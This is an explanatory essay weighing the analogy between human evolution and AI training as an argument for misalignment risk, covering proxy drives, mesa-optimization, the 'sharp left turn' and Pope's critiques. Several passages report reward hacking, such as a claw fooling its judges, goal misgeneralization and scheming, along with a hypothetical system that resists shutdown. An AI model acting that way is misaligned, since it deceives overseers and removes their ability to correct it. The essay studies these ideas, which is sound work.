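# Human drives, genetic fitness and modern technology as an analogy for AI training

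## Why natural selection produces drives instead of a wish to spread genes

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when their carriers leave more surviving descendants. It shaped the human brain, along with motives such as hunger, a liking for sweet things, sexual desire and the wish for other people's respect. In the conditions where these motives evolved, acting on them tended to spread a person's genes. But hardly anyone wants to spread genes for its own sake, and people now satisfy many of the same motives in ways that leave no descendants, such as drinking diet soda, having sex with contraception or earning a promotion at work. Some writers on artificial intelligence take this history as a warning that AI systems may come out of training with goals their makers never intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do so in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement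 to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Judging this argument, the evolution analogy, requires some knowledge of biology and machine learning.

### Fitness and inclusive fitness

In biology, fitness means reproductive success. The simplest measure counts surviving offspring, but relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene can also spread when its carrier helps kin to reproduce. Inclusive fitness counts an organism's own offspring plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help. It weights the extra offspring by relatedness, the chance that the relative shares a given gene through common descent. Relatedness is 1/2 between full siblings and 1/8 between first cousins.

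Suppose a woman can raise three children if she keeps all her food for her own household. If she shares it with her sister, she raises two, and her sister raises three more than she would have raised alone. Sharing scores 2 + (3 × 1/2) = 3.5, against 3 for keeping the food, so genes that incline people to this kind of help will spread. Had she fed a first cousin instead, the score would be 2 + (3 × 1/8) = 2.375, and those genes would dwindle. (Only the extra children count. Those the sister would have had anyway add nothing to the woman's inclusive fitness.)

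Nobody in the example does this sum. The woman may simply love her sister.

Fitness in this sense describes a type of organism, as the anthropologist Donald Symons stressed in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990). It is the number of offspring a design produces on average, because chance events such as lightning can kill even a very well-designed animal. Small differences in this average are enough for a design to spread. Suppose that in a simplified population, where each offspring copies one parent, one individual in a thousand carries a variant that gives its carriers 1 percent more offspring than the others. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, and the variant reaches half the population after about 700 generations. For humans that is something like 17,000 years, during which no family could have noticed the advantage.

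Natural selection has no foresight. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides warned that people readily read goals into any process with feedback, then attribute evolution's supposed goal to the organism. The economist Lionel Page, in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* (2026), defends calling evolution a "designer" as long as people remember that this is a metaphor. He adds that selection has no purpose but isn't mere chance, because mutations arise at random but whether they last depends on how they affect reproduction.

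### Executing adaptations and seeking fitness

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* defines an adaptation as a trait that exists today because it helped ancestors solve a recurring problem. An organism could in principle reproduce well in two ways. An "adaptation-executer" has adaptations, such as tastes, fears and attachments, that operate whenever the right signal appears. A "fitness-maximizer" aims to reproduce and works out, case by case, what would serve that aim. Both terms come from Tooby and Cosmides, and Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) uses them in its title.

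Yudkowsky uses the taste bud to separate three things that people ordinarily lump together when they talk about "purpose": its cause, its shape and its consequence. The cause is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate fruit and had children who survived. The shape is what is physically there, a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that makes the eater want more of the same sort of food. Reproduction is part of the cause but not of the shape. The consequence today may be that the eater chooses chocolate, gains weight, gets fewer dates and has fewer children. Yudkowsky's essay has no data for the last steps in that chain, but the distinction doesn't depend on them.

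The two models also predict different behavior. According to *adaptation executors*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, a person who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant if taste buds tracked fitness, but people on that diet still like cheeseburgers.

The taste bud fits its ancestral environment, the conditions under which selection favored it. Tooby and Cosmides define this environment as a statistical composite, not a particular place such as a savanna. The composite includes every feature of past surroundings that affected reproduction through the trait, weighted by how often the feature occurred and how large its effect was. Each adaptation therefore has its own ancestral environment, and the one for the eye differs from the one for language.

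Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that raised fitness in its ancestral environment no longer does so because conditions have changed. It affects particular traits because only some conditions change. Symons noted that an environment is novel if at least one feature that matters to the species has left its historical range, even though most features, such as gravity, have stayed the same. He gave the example of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had only recently encountered tobacco and cannabis. The anthropologist Robert Bailey knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day to get a supply that would last twelve hours. The habit ruined smokers' health. It was also associated with lower material wealth, and wealthier Efe men were more likely to obtain wives. If people were fitness-maximizers,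 the habit would have to bring some hidden reproductive benefit. Symons instead explained it by the drugs' effect on brain mechanisms that evolved without them.

### Why selection favors proxies

In 1988 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested instead that the variety of social life within a species might come from a single underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible. Symons answered that a mind built on that rule would be like a chess program whose only instruction was "win", which specifies the goal but not the moves to reach it.

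Tooby and Cosmides supported this point with an example from the Israeli kibbutzim. Children who live in close contact from infancy rarely desire each other as adults, and through most of human history this kept siblings from inbreeding. The mechanism relies on early contact as a cue because it cannot detect kinship directly. Kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups, and these children too grew up with little sexual interest in one another, even though they were eligible partners. Tooby and Cosmides argued that every decision rule needs cues, and that any cue that is informative in one environment could mislead in another. A rule meant to maximize fitness in all possible environments therefore could not rely on any cue and would have to choose at random.

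This argument seems right, but it only rules out a device that maximizes fitness in every conceivable world. An animal could still want descendants and pursue that goal competently in the one world it knows, as a person who has read a little biology could decide to do. Explaining why selection did not produce such an animal requires looking at what the goal would demand of a brain.

The most obvious problem with a wish to spread genes is the amount of computation it would require. Page imagines a designer who must build an agent for a rich and changing world. The designer can't rely on a stored response for every situation, because situations never repeat exactly, and the agent would get stuck in a loop, like a character in an old video game, as soon as something unforeseen happened. So the agent has to make its own choices. Page calls it absurdly demanding to give the agent the ultimate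 goal and have it calculate the expected reproductive result of each possible action. Even for a single piece of fruit, the agent would have to work out how the sugar would affect its body weight, and how that would affect illness, mating and the survival of grandchildren, which would take so long that the fruit would rot before it finished.

An animal can't learn which choices spread its genes the way it learns which berries make it sick, because the results come far too late. A human parent finds out how many children reached adulthood decades after the choices that mattered, and a whole lifetime yields only one such result, which depends on thousands of decisions. As Tooby and Cosmides put it, fitness is unobservable at the moment of action, so even an animal that plans has to rely on cues that went along with fitness in the past. Sweetness is one such cue, and an animal can taste it at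 once. Natural selection can work with the slow, noisy signal of reproductive success because it adds up results across whole populations and many generations, which is enough to favor a trait like a liking for sugar.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes the same point about artificial agents in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021): when the true objective gives slow feedback, agents that pursue a proxy with faster feedback have an advantage. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must make a long series of correct moves before seeing any sign of success. Programs do better at the game when they are also rewarded for curiosity, meaning for finding sights they could not predict.

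The third reason is that humans had no concept of a gene until very recently. Carlsmith argues that a brain that represents "passing on my genes" and adopts this as its aim is much harder to evolve than one that cares about injury, sex, power and knowledge. Selection also works through small changes that each have to improve fitness, and a partial concept of heredity would probably have improved it very little. This reason depends more on the accidents of history than the other two do. Carlsmith allows that the outcome might be different if selection began with creatures that were already sophisticated thinkers.

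People therefore inherited a general ability to plan and proxy drives, which are motives for things other than fitness that tended to raise fitness in the environment where they evolved. Scott Alexander gives an everyday example in the essay *Willpower, Human and Machine*. Evolution gave him hunger, and he worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening a refrigerator and eating a slice of Swiss cheese.

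The evolution analogy relies mainly on three of these drives. Sweetness marked foods rich in sugar, and liking them helped ancestors who were often short of calories. Saccharin now provides the taste without the nourishment. Sexual desire led to children often enough that an understanding of conception was unnecessary. With contraception, couples can now satisfy the desire without having a child. Status, a person's standing in the eyes of others, tended to go with reproductive success in ancestral groups. People can now pursue it through careers that leave them childless.

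Selection inside a computer can produce attachments of this kind as well. Carlsmith relates, at second hand, an experiment in which David Ackley and Michael Littman evolved simulated creatures in a world where trees gave shelter from predators. The creatures developed so strong an attraction to trees that in old age they starved sooner than leave them. (They were past reproducing by then, so the starvation cost them no offspring and selection had nothing to correct. That makes it a tamer case than it sounds.)

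### Gradient descent and reward

Engineers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent. A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The biggest networks have many billions of them. In each round, a program runs the network on some examples and measures the error, which is the gap between the network's output and the desired output. The program then computes how a slight change in each parameter would affect the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. Each parameter *w* becomes *w* − η × (∂E/∂w), where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with *w*, and η is a small step size.

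Carlsmith uses a toy example from the AI researcher Evan Hubinger, in which a system learns to reach the exit of a maze and every exit in the training mazes has a green arrow. Suppose the system rates each spot by adding *a* if the spot is an exit and *b* if it has an arrow, then walks to the spot with the highest rating. The desired rating is 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else.

Start with *a* and *b* both at 0. The exit gets a rating of 0, and the squared error is (0 − 1)² = 1. The error's rate of change is the same for both parameters, 2 × (*a* + *b* − 1) = −2, so a step size of 0.1 raises each to 0.2. The error drops to (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. Further rounds bring both parameters close to 0.5 and the error close to zero, so the training has succeeded by every available measure.

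If the arrow is at a dead end instead, the exit and the arrow each score 0.5. The training mazes could not have separated the two, because every pair of *a* and *b* that adds up to 1 would have had a perfect score, including a pure exit-seeker (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) and a pure arrow-seeker (*a* = 0, *b* = 1). In this toy model, the starting point determines which pair training reaches. If *b* begins at 0.6 and *a* at 0, training ends at *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8, and the system heads for the arrow. In a real network, the result also depends on which pattern is easier to learn. Carlsmith's point about proxies applies here too, since a proxy is often simpler than the thing it stands for.

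Many tasks have no correct output to compare the system's output with. For these, reinforcement learning uses a reward, which is a number that grades what the system did, and training adjusts the parameters to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a standard recipe for large language models. Developers first train the network on a large amount of data, mainly by having it predict text, and then apply reinforcement learning with a reward that reflects human judgments of its answers. The training program uses the reward to change the parameters, and the network need not want the reward or even represent it.

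This can go wrong in two places, and the first is the score, which may be faulty. A system is reward hacking when it gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Ngo and colleagues cite a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball. Human judges watched through a camera, and the claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be holding it.

Even if the score is fine, the system may learn a different goal from the one being scored, which is called inner misalignment. If such a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training, this is called goal misgeneralization. In an experiment that Ngo and colleagues summarize, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening boxes, each of which used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so an agent that grabbed every key did well. In the test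 there were more keys than boxes, and the agents skillfully kept collecting keys they could not use.

Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question how often this will happen in more capable systems. Simpler and faster proxies have the advantages already described, but he points out that once systems are sophisticated enough to understand what they are scored on in training, the system that scores best may be the one that wants exactly that.

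## The argument that human history is a warning about AI training

Defenders of the evolution analogy phrase it in different ways, but most versions share these steps:

1. Natural selection shaped human brains according to one criterion, inclusive fitness.
2. Humans nevertheless want other things, such as sweetness, sex and status, which tended to raise fitness in the ancestral environment.
3. Technology gave people new ways to get these things, and many of the new ways do nothing for fitness.
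4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that matters. It changes a system's inner workings according to how well the system performs, without specifying what the system should want.
5. Highly capable AI systems will pursue goals.
6. So a capable AI system will probably want things that went along with a high score in training, and not what the score measured.
7. Once the system is capable enough to get those things in new ways, it will stop doing what its makers trained it to do.

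Steps 1 to 3 describe human history, steps 4 and 5 are assumptions about AI, and steps 6 and 7 are the conclusions. Writers often leave step 5 unstated. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, defends this step by arguing that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal.

### Three claims of different strength

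The most modest use of this history is as an existence proof: optimizing for X can produce a mind that doesn't want X. This needs only steps 1 and 2, because a single case is enough to refute the rule that optimizing for a goal always instills it. (Someone who holds the rule only for gradient descent can shrug the human case off.)

Soares hopes step 2 is uncontroversial. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, he imagines an offer to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that better calculates where to settle and find food. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept. He also asks whether parents would think their children had lost almost all their value if the children moved to silicon and no longer had genomes.

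Yudkowsky and Soares report an informal poll on the same point in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, a page of their book's online supplement. The poll asked people whether they would pay a "shady superbeing" $1 to make a million children born the next year each carry one of the respondent's chromosomes. More than 1,500 people answered, and 48.9 percent declined. At $10,000, only 30 percent accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer to having about 21,739 children, a million divided by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a child gets only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the figure should be nearer 43,500, which makes the refusals even more striking. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, since Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are not a representative sample and some may have distrusted the superbeing.

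A stronger, statistical claim is that optimizing for X usually fails to produce a mind that wants X. To apply this claim to AI, a person also has to accept steps 4 and 5 and have some reason to think the human case is typical.

The third claim, about timing, is that the gap between a system's drives and what its makers trained it for shows only after a jump in capability. This relies on step 3 and two further assumptions. During training, the system's drives must lead to nearly the same actions that its makers want, and capability must then grow too fast for anyone to notice and correct the gap in time. A developer who believes that trained systems usually pick up proxy drives could still be fairly relaxed if those drives became apparent while the systems were weak, but the timing claim implies that they would not.

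### Inner and outer optimization

Yudkowsky gave an early version of the comparison in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he asked why evolution made brains that would invent condoms, when minds that cared only about inclusive fitness would have had sex purely to reproduce. AI researchers also got the term "optimization daemon" from discussions of humans and evolution. It refers to an optimizer that arises inside something another process is optimizing. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) wanted to replace the term because they thought it was misleading and too suggestive of human psychology.

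Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search, so it isn't an optimizer, although the person who designed it was one. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through settings of a network's parameters. The network it finds may also search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. In that case, they call gradient descent the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, using *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*.

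Each optimizer has an objective. Gradient descent compares networks by the base objective, such as average reward. The network compares plans by its mesa-objective, which no programmer writes down. Training arrives at some mesa-objective that gave good results on the training data.

This leaves two places for a mismatch. Outer alignment means the base objective matches what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means the mesa-objective matches the base objective. The simulated claw that fooled its judges was a failure of outer alignment, because the score didn't measure what the programmers intended. The agents that hoarded keys look like a failure of inner alignment, if they did any internal search. After training, a mesa-optimizer chooses its actions by the mesa-objective alone, so wherever the two objectives differ, it will competently pursue the wrong one.

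Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. Natural selection is the base optimizer, and inclusive fitness is its base objective. Plants follow rules of thumb that selection has built into them, while human brains search for ways to reach goals. This search lets people do things that are new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. Some of these new behaviors, such as deciding not to have children, are bad for fitness. In a footnote, they say that they don't expect the comparison to "live up to intense scrutiny" and offer it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". They draw no conclusion from it about how often training goes wrong, and they say the conditions that lead training to produce mesa-optimizers are very poorly understood.

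### The sharp left turn

In June 2022 Yudkowsky drew far stronger conclusions from the same history. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is his list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, to kill everyone. One is that even hard training on an exact score doesn't create a mind that keeps pursuing that score in new conditions. Yudkowsky writes that this happened "in the only case we know about". He adds a theoretical reason to expect it again, which is that a limited search will find solutions that merely score well before it finds one that pursues what the score measures.

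Yudkowsky also expects many problems with AI to appear almost together after a sharp gain in capability, as he thinks happened in human history. He estimates that farming began some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year "takeoff" of modern humans, and it did not immediately separate human wants from reproduction. Contraception and much other technology came later, in a burst that was very short by the standards of natural selection. Many of the conditions that had tied human wants to fitness then stopped holding at about the same time.

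Yudkowsky also explains why abilities should survive such a change when goals do not. The world corrects mistaken beliefs, as when an animal misjudges a ledge and falls, but it has no comparable way of correcting wants. If an animal's wants have matched fitness in every situation so far, it is not harmed by the fact that they would conflict with fitness in other situations. Human abilities therefore extended as far as landing on the Moon, while human attachment to reproduction did not keep up.

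Also in 2022, Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* developed this idea into what he called the "sharp left turn", in which a system begins to work very well in fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but the training that kept it aligned fails to carry over. The system need not rewrite itself to become smarter, and humans never did so either. Soares means the kind of generality that humans have and chimpanzees lack, and his central analogy is the apes that became general thinkers and invented condoms.

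He illustrates the turn with a fictional team called OpenMind. Its engineers train AI systems in video games to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*. The training works, and the team concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes general. It still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, because that helps with any goal, but it is no longer willing to be shut down, because almost any goal is easier to reach if it keeps running.

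Soares compares good thinking to a well that minds slide into from many directions, since very different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate reasoning. Those skills serve any goal, so learning them doesn't determine what a system wants, and he sees no equally strong pull toward the goals its makers prefer. But a system's goal could also stay where training left it, so the comparison doesn't show that a system would lose a good goal it already had. To reach that conclusion, Soares also needs the pressure to resist shutdown and other restraints, along with the human precedent.

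That precedent supports the timing claim less well than it seems to. Natural selection takes many generations to respond to contraception, so even a technology that spreads over a few generations arrives too quickly for selection to keep up. Engineers can retrain an AI system much sooner. They would face the same problem only if capabilities jumped before they could respond, or if they couldn't see that something was wrong. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) finds no clear reason in the book to expect a clean break between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones too powerful to stop. Without such a break, developers could keep improving their methods with each generation of systems.

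### Ice cream and sucralose

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) presents the analogy to general readers in its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". In one example, an alien tries to predict what humans will end up liking. According to a course blog at Bucknell University, the alien fails to guess ice cream because nothing about hunter-gatherers suggests that they would prefer frozen cream to a big piece of meat.

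Sucralose, like saccharin, satisfies the taste for sugar without providing nourishment. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares this to AI training. Developers can't directly install a wish to be helpful, so they train on outward signs of it, such as people's approval. A system with more power than it had in training might find that drugging people is the best way to get them to express happiness. Or it might have some odder preference whose satisfaction is as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

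Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that engineers can't foresee what a trained system will care about, and that this may be unpredictable even in principle. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases them as saying that you can infer little about what a mind will want in other conditions from how selection or training produced it.

The food examples support a weaker version of this. Someone who could never have guessed ice cream might still have guessed that people would go to great lengths for sweet and fatty food. Soares comes close to granting this in a 2025 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* He says that an observer who saw ancestral humans "going to town on honeycomb" might have had an inkling of their sweet tooth. Such a rough guess could be very useful to engineers. If they suspect that a system is drawn to approval, they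 can test what it will do to get it.

The chapter's case rests only partly on evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that if every complication in a system's wants appeared early and were easy to fix, only a foolish developer would cause a disaster. But they expect some complications to stay hidden, and others to appear only after AI systems have reflected on their own goals or built new AI systems. Kraus still thinks the book relies heavily on natural selection, a process with no engineer to pause it and run clever tests.

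### Why good behavior in training counts for little

In the Clearer Thinking interview, Soares uses two theories about ancestral humans to explain why the analogy could hold even though today's AI systems are mostly helpful. One theory is that ancestral humans care about reproductive fitness, and the other is that they care about different things and will invent birth control once they have the technology. Both theories predict that they will reproduce successfully, and more so as they get smarter, so an observer can't tell which is true by counting their children.

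On the supplement page with the poll, Yudkowsky and Soares give an AI example similar to the maze with green arrows. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red might like red barns, but it could also paint the barn red because it likes smooth arm movements, bright colors or approving looks from the owner.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks an AI system is equally likely to care about helping people or to have odd drives that merely coincide with helpfulness. Suppose also that the system has a 99 percent chance of behaving well throughout ordinary use if it cares, and a 95 percent chance if it has the odd drives. Good behavior would then be weak evidence that the system cares, raising the probability from 50 percent to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or about 51 percent.

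Unusual situations are more informative. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases from such situations of AI systems cheating, flattering and scheming as evidence of strange drives. Suppose a caring system would misbehave in 10 percent of stressful tests and one with strange drives in 60 percent. Someone who starts at even odds and sees the system misbehave in one test should put the probability of strange drives at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86 percent. But if the system behaves well in the test, the probability that it cares rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69 percent.

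Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, complains that people worried about alignment often count strange behavior in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behavior in new situations as evidence that it is easy. His complaint is fair. Soares's point about the two theories covers only situations in which both predict the same thing, and a stressful test is useful because the theories predict different things there. The early incidents are also in tension with the timing claim. If they reveal a gap between what systems want and what developers trained them for, that gap appeared before a jump in capability.

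Soares would also give little weight to an AI that answers moral questions well. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees little reason to think this would make enhanced chimpanzees that understood inclusive fitness more likely than enhanced squirrels to remove their own hunger and eat purely for fitness. Some readers object that this makes his view unfalsifiable. He replies that he is naming in advance the results that wouldn't count against it, and he concedes that, inconveniently, skeptics may stay skeptical until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might systems that passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He can't yet say which thresholds, so nobody else could run the second test.

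### Arguing from a single case

Human evolution counts as only one case, however many people are alive today, because they all share the same evolutionary history. Yudkowsky answers in *AGI Ruin* that it is the only relevant case. He argues that critics who prefer other evidence rely on cases in which no outer optimization process produced a general intelligence, and give little weight to the one case in which this did happen.

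That is a good reason not to ignore the human case, but one case can't show how often such failures happen. If the only trial so far has failed, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from few trials, gives a chance of (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or two in three, that the next will fail too. This is well below the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares express, and even that figure assumes that training an AI is another trial of the same kind.

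The statistical claim therefore rests mostly on theory, chiefly the argument that many different sets of drives would produce the same behavior in training. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Soares appeals to such theory, to the human case, and to odd behavior in current AI systems. The human case is best understood as one test that the theory has passed.

Carlsmith doubts that all of the theory applies to AI. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could use, but a language model learns early, from human text, what helpfulness and honesty mean, so these concepts are at least available to shape its motives. He accepts that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this point in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of their supplement, noting that a person can predict what drunk people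 will say without getting drunk.

On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the charge that gradient descent and natural selection are too different to compare. They accept that the differences are large but argue that these make matters worse. Natural selection had to specify a whole brain through a genome of about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. The genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying is advantageous, and making people really care about their friends was a simple way to make them look like good friends. Networks trained by gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so gradient descent needs this shortcut much less. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even evolution, rerun from around the jellyfish stage, would produce human values again.

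If this is right, it is a reason to doubt that AI systems will come to share human kindness. But it doesn't support step 4, because it relies on differences between the two processes. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn on that page against generic biological analogies, because gradient descent is so unlike natural selection. They still hold that both processes "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior", and the case for expecting AI systems to repeat the human pattern depends on that similarity being enough.

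## The objection that natural selection is a poor model of gradient descent

Critics of the evolution analogy often dispute its fourth step, the claim that gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that matters. The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects this claim in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), as do Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that natural selection shapes behavior only indirectly. It changes a genome, which helps build a brain, which then spends decades learning from experience. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the parameters that produce the behavior.

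Defenders of the analogy usually admit that natural selection and gradient descent differ. *The Standard Analogy* is a dialogue between Doomimir, a pessimist about AI, and Simplicia, an optimist. Doomimir accepts the differences but says they don't affect the lessons he draws from the analogy. Some of them do, though not always in the way critics suggest.

### What a genome can specify

The human genome has 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or about 6 billion bits (750 megabytes). An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, though estimates vary several-fold. That is about one bit of genome for every 17,000 connections, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. The genome is therefore too small to specify the strength of each connection. It can specify rules for growing a brain, and some circuits that make sugar pleasant and injury painful, but the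 rest has to be learned.

A language model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, contains 16 trillion bits, about 2,700 times as many as the human genome. Gradient descent can change all of them. The closest thing to a genome in AI is the much smaller program that sets up the training run by specifying the network's layout, the learning rule and the reward. Engineers write that program, and gradient descent does not change it.

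Raw parameter counts probably exaggerate how much more information a model holds than the genome. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman defends the comparison between training and evolution, but lists as a weak point that language models already have more parameters than human DNA has information. One reader replied that models have so many parameters only because densely connected networks run efficiently on current hardware, and that the part responsible for a model's abilities is probably far smaller. That may be so, but even if that part were a thousand times smaller than the full model, it would hold more than twice as much information as the genome.

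Barnett and colleagues compare natural selection to a procedure that trains a training algorithm, which then trains a network. Someone who knew only the outer procedure's objective would struggle to predict the network's quirks. They argue that this difficulty is very little evidence of how well people can predict a network when they know the objective and data used to train it directly.

The maze example shows how much direct access can help. Training had left the system rating exits at *a* = 0.5 and green arrows at *b* = 0.5. Suppose its engineers suspect that the arrows are misleading it and add a maze in which the exit has no arrow and an arrow marks a dead end. The squared error is now (*a* − 1)² at the exit and *b*² at the arrow. One update with a step size of 0.1 moves *a* to 0.6 and *b* to 0.4, and further updates take them to 1 and 0. Natural selection could have made this correction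 only if a heritable variant arose that weakened the attraction to arrows without damaging anything else. Pope calls the engineers' method "white-box" optimization because it has access to the system's inner workings. He argues that it gives better control even if the person using it has no idea how the system works.

But the extra maze fixed the system. Without it, full access to *a* and *b* would only have brought the error to zero faster, and the arrow would still have been worth 0.5. Precise control over parameters gives precise control over behavior on the training data, and a network with more parameters usually has more ways to fit the same data. So the small size of the genome helps explain why selection relied on crude drives. It is a reason to expect a smaller gap in AI than in humans, provided the engineers know what to look for, but it doesn't show that there will be no gap.

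### Two people or two training runs

Pope also doubts that modern humans are an example of a trained system going wrong in new conditions. A brain starts learning at birth, from its own surroundings, so Pope sees a hunter-gatherer and an office worker as two separate training runs of the same kind of learner, and finds it unsurprising that they turn out differently. The usual account, in which humans were trained in one world and then placed in another, would fit a person who grew up as a hunter-gatherer and moved to a city as an adult.

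In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds Pope's argument not very reassuring. If Pope is right, a system's goals depend heavily on the details of its data and training conditions, and developers change both with every new system.

Pope's description works well for acquired tastes, such as a liking for the food people grew up with. It works less well for the circuits that make sugar pleasant, because newborn babies already like sweetness. Natural selection built those circuits under conditions that have since changed. In AI terms, they are closer to a reward function than to a trained network, and a person drinking diet soda is more like a system that has found a loophole in its reward than one that has learned the wrong goal.

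Pope says that people often try to save the analogy by comparing the programmers to evolution. He rejects this because programmers choose their methods for reasons that have no counterpart in biology. That is a good objection to using evolution to forecast the programmers' mistakes. It does not refute the more basic lesson that a learner can trigger a built-in signal without getting what the signal stood for. But AI engineers had already learned that from reward hacking, so the human case adds little.

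### What each death erases

Most of Pope's essay concerns the timing claim, that human abilities took off suddenly and AI abilities may do the same. He attributes the human takeoff to a flaw in how evolution accumulates knowledge. In most species, nearly everything a generation learns is lost when its members die, and all that remains is a slight change in which genes are common.

To show how much learning is lost, Pope supposes that a brain makes two learning updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. One brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes to make one. Culture let humans pass some of this learning to their children. If they passed on even one part in 10,000, that would equal 120,000 brain updates, so culture would advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes. The rate of two updates per second is a guess, which Pope calls conservative,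 and the calculation assumes that a brain update is worth at least as much as a step of selection. On this account, human brains had been improving smoothly, and the takeoff came when culture prevented most of the loss of learning between generations.

The table compares these figures with those for a hypothetical large AI training run on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with one update for every 15 million tokens.

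| Process | What it changes | Size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The genome | 6 billion bits | 1 per generation, or 15,000 in 300,000 years |
| Learning in one human life | Connections in a brain | About 100 trillion connections | 1.2 billion in 20 years, on Pope's assumption |
| Gradient descent | A model's parameters | 1 trillion parameters, or 16 trillion bits | About 1 million |

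The model keeps its parameters from one update to the next, so training has no counterpart to the death of a generation. Pope argues that developers could reproduce the human takeoff only by creating an inner learner whose training objective doesn't include human values, giving it billions of times as much optimization as the outer process and letting it run unsupervised. He says no sane developer would do this. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps, a failure from which other car makers have nothing to learn.

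Since Pope wrote in 2023, AI training has become slightly more like the process he describes. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before they answer, and reinforcement learning updates the parameters only after a batch of these attempts. That is still far fewer than a billion steps per update, and the update also acts directly on the parameters that produced those steps.

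AI systems also lose what they learn after training. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so what a user teaches it in one conversation is gone in the next unless a separate memory carries it over. Pope's own reasoning suggests that a good remedy could speed up progress, though probably by much less than culture did for humans.

Some critics think Pope has the human history wrong. Animals passed on what they learned long before human culture. The young of many species copy their parents, and beavers inherit dams. If passing on more was so useful, it is odd that selection didn't favor it sooner. The takeoff may owe as much to fire, which made food easier to digest, or to language, which made it easier to cooperate. Or culture may have become a second kind of evolution once useful practices began to spread from person to person faster than they died out. If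 an event like that set off the human takeoff, a similar one among AI systems might also be abrupt.

A defender of Pope could reply that copying isn't the same as accumulating knowledge. A young animal that imitates its mother learns about as much as she knew, while human children build on what their parents knew. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why accumulation began in only one species, and Pope needs to know that before he can say that nothing similar will happen with AI.

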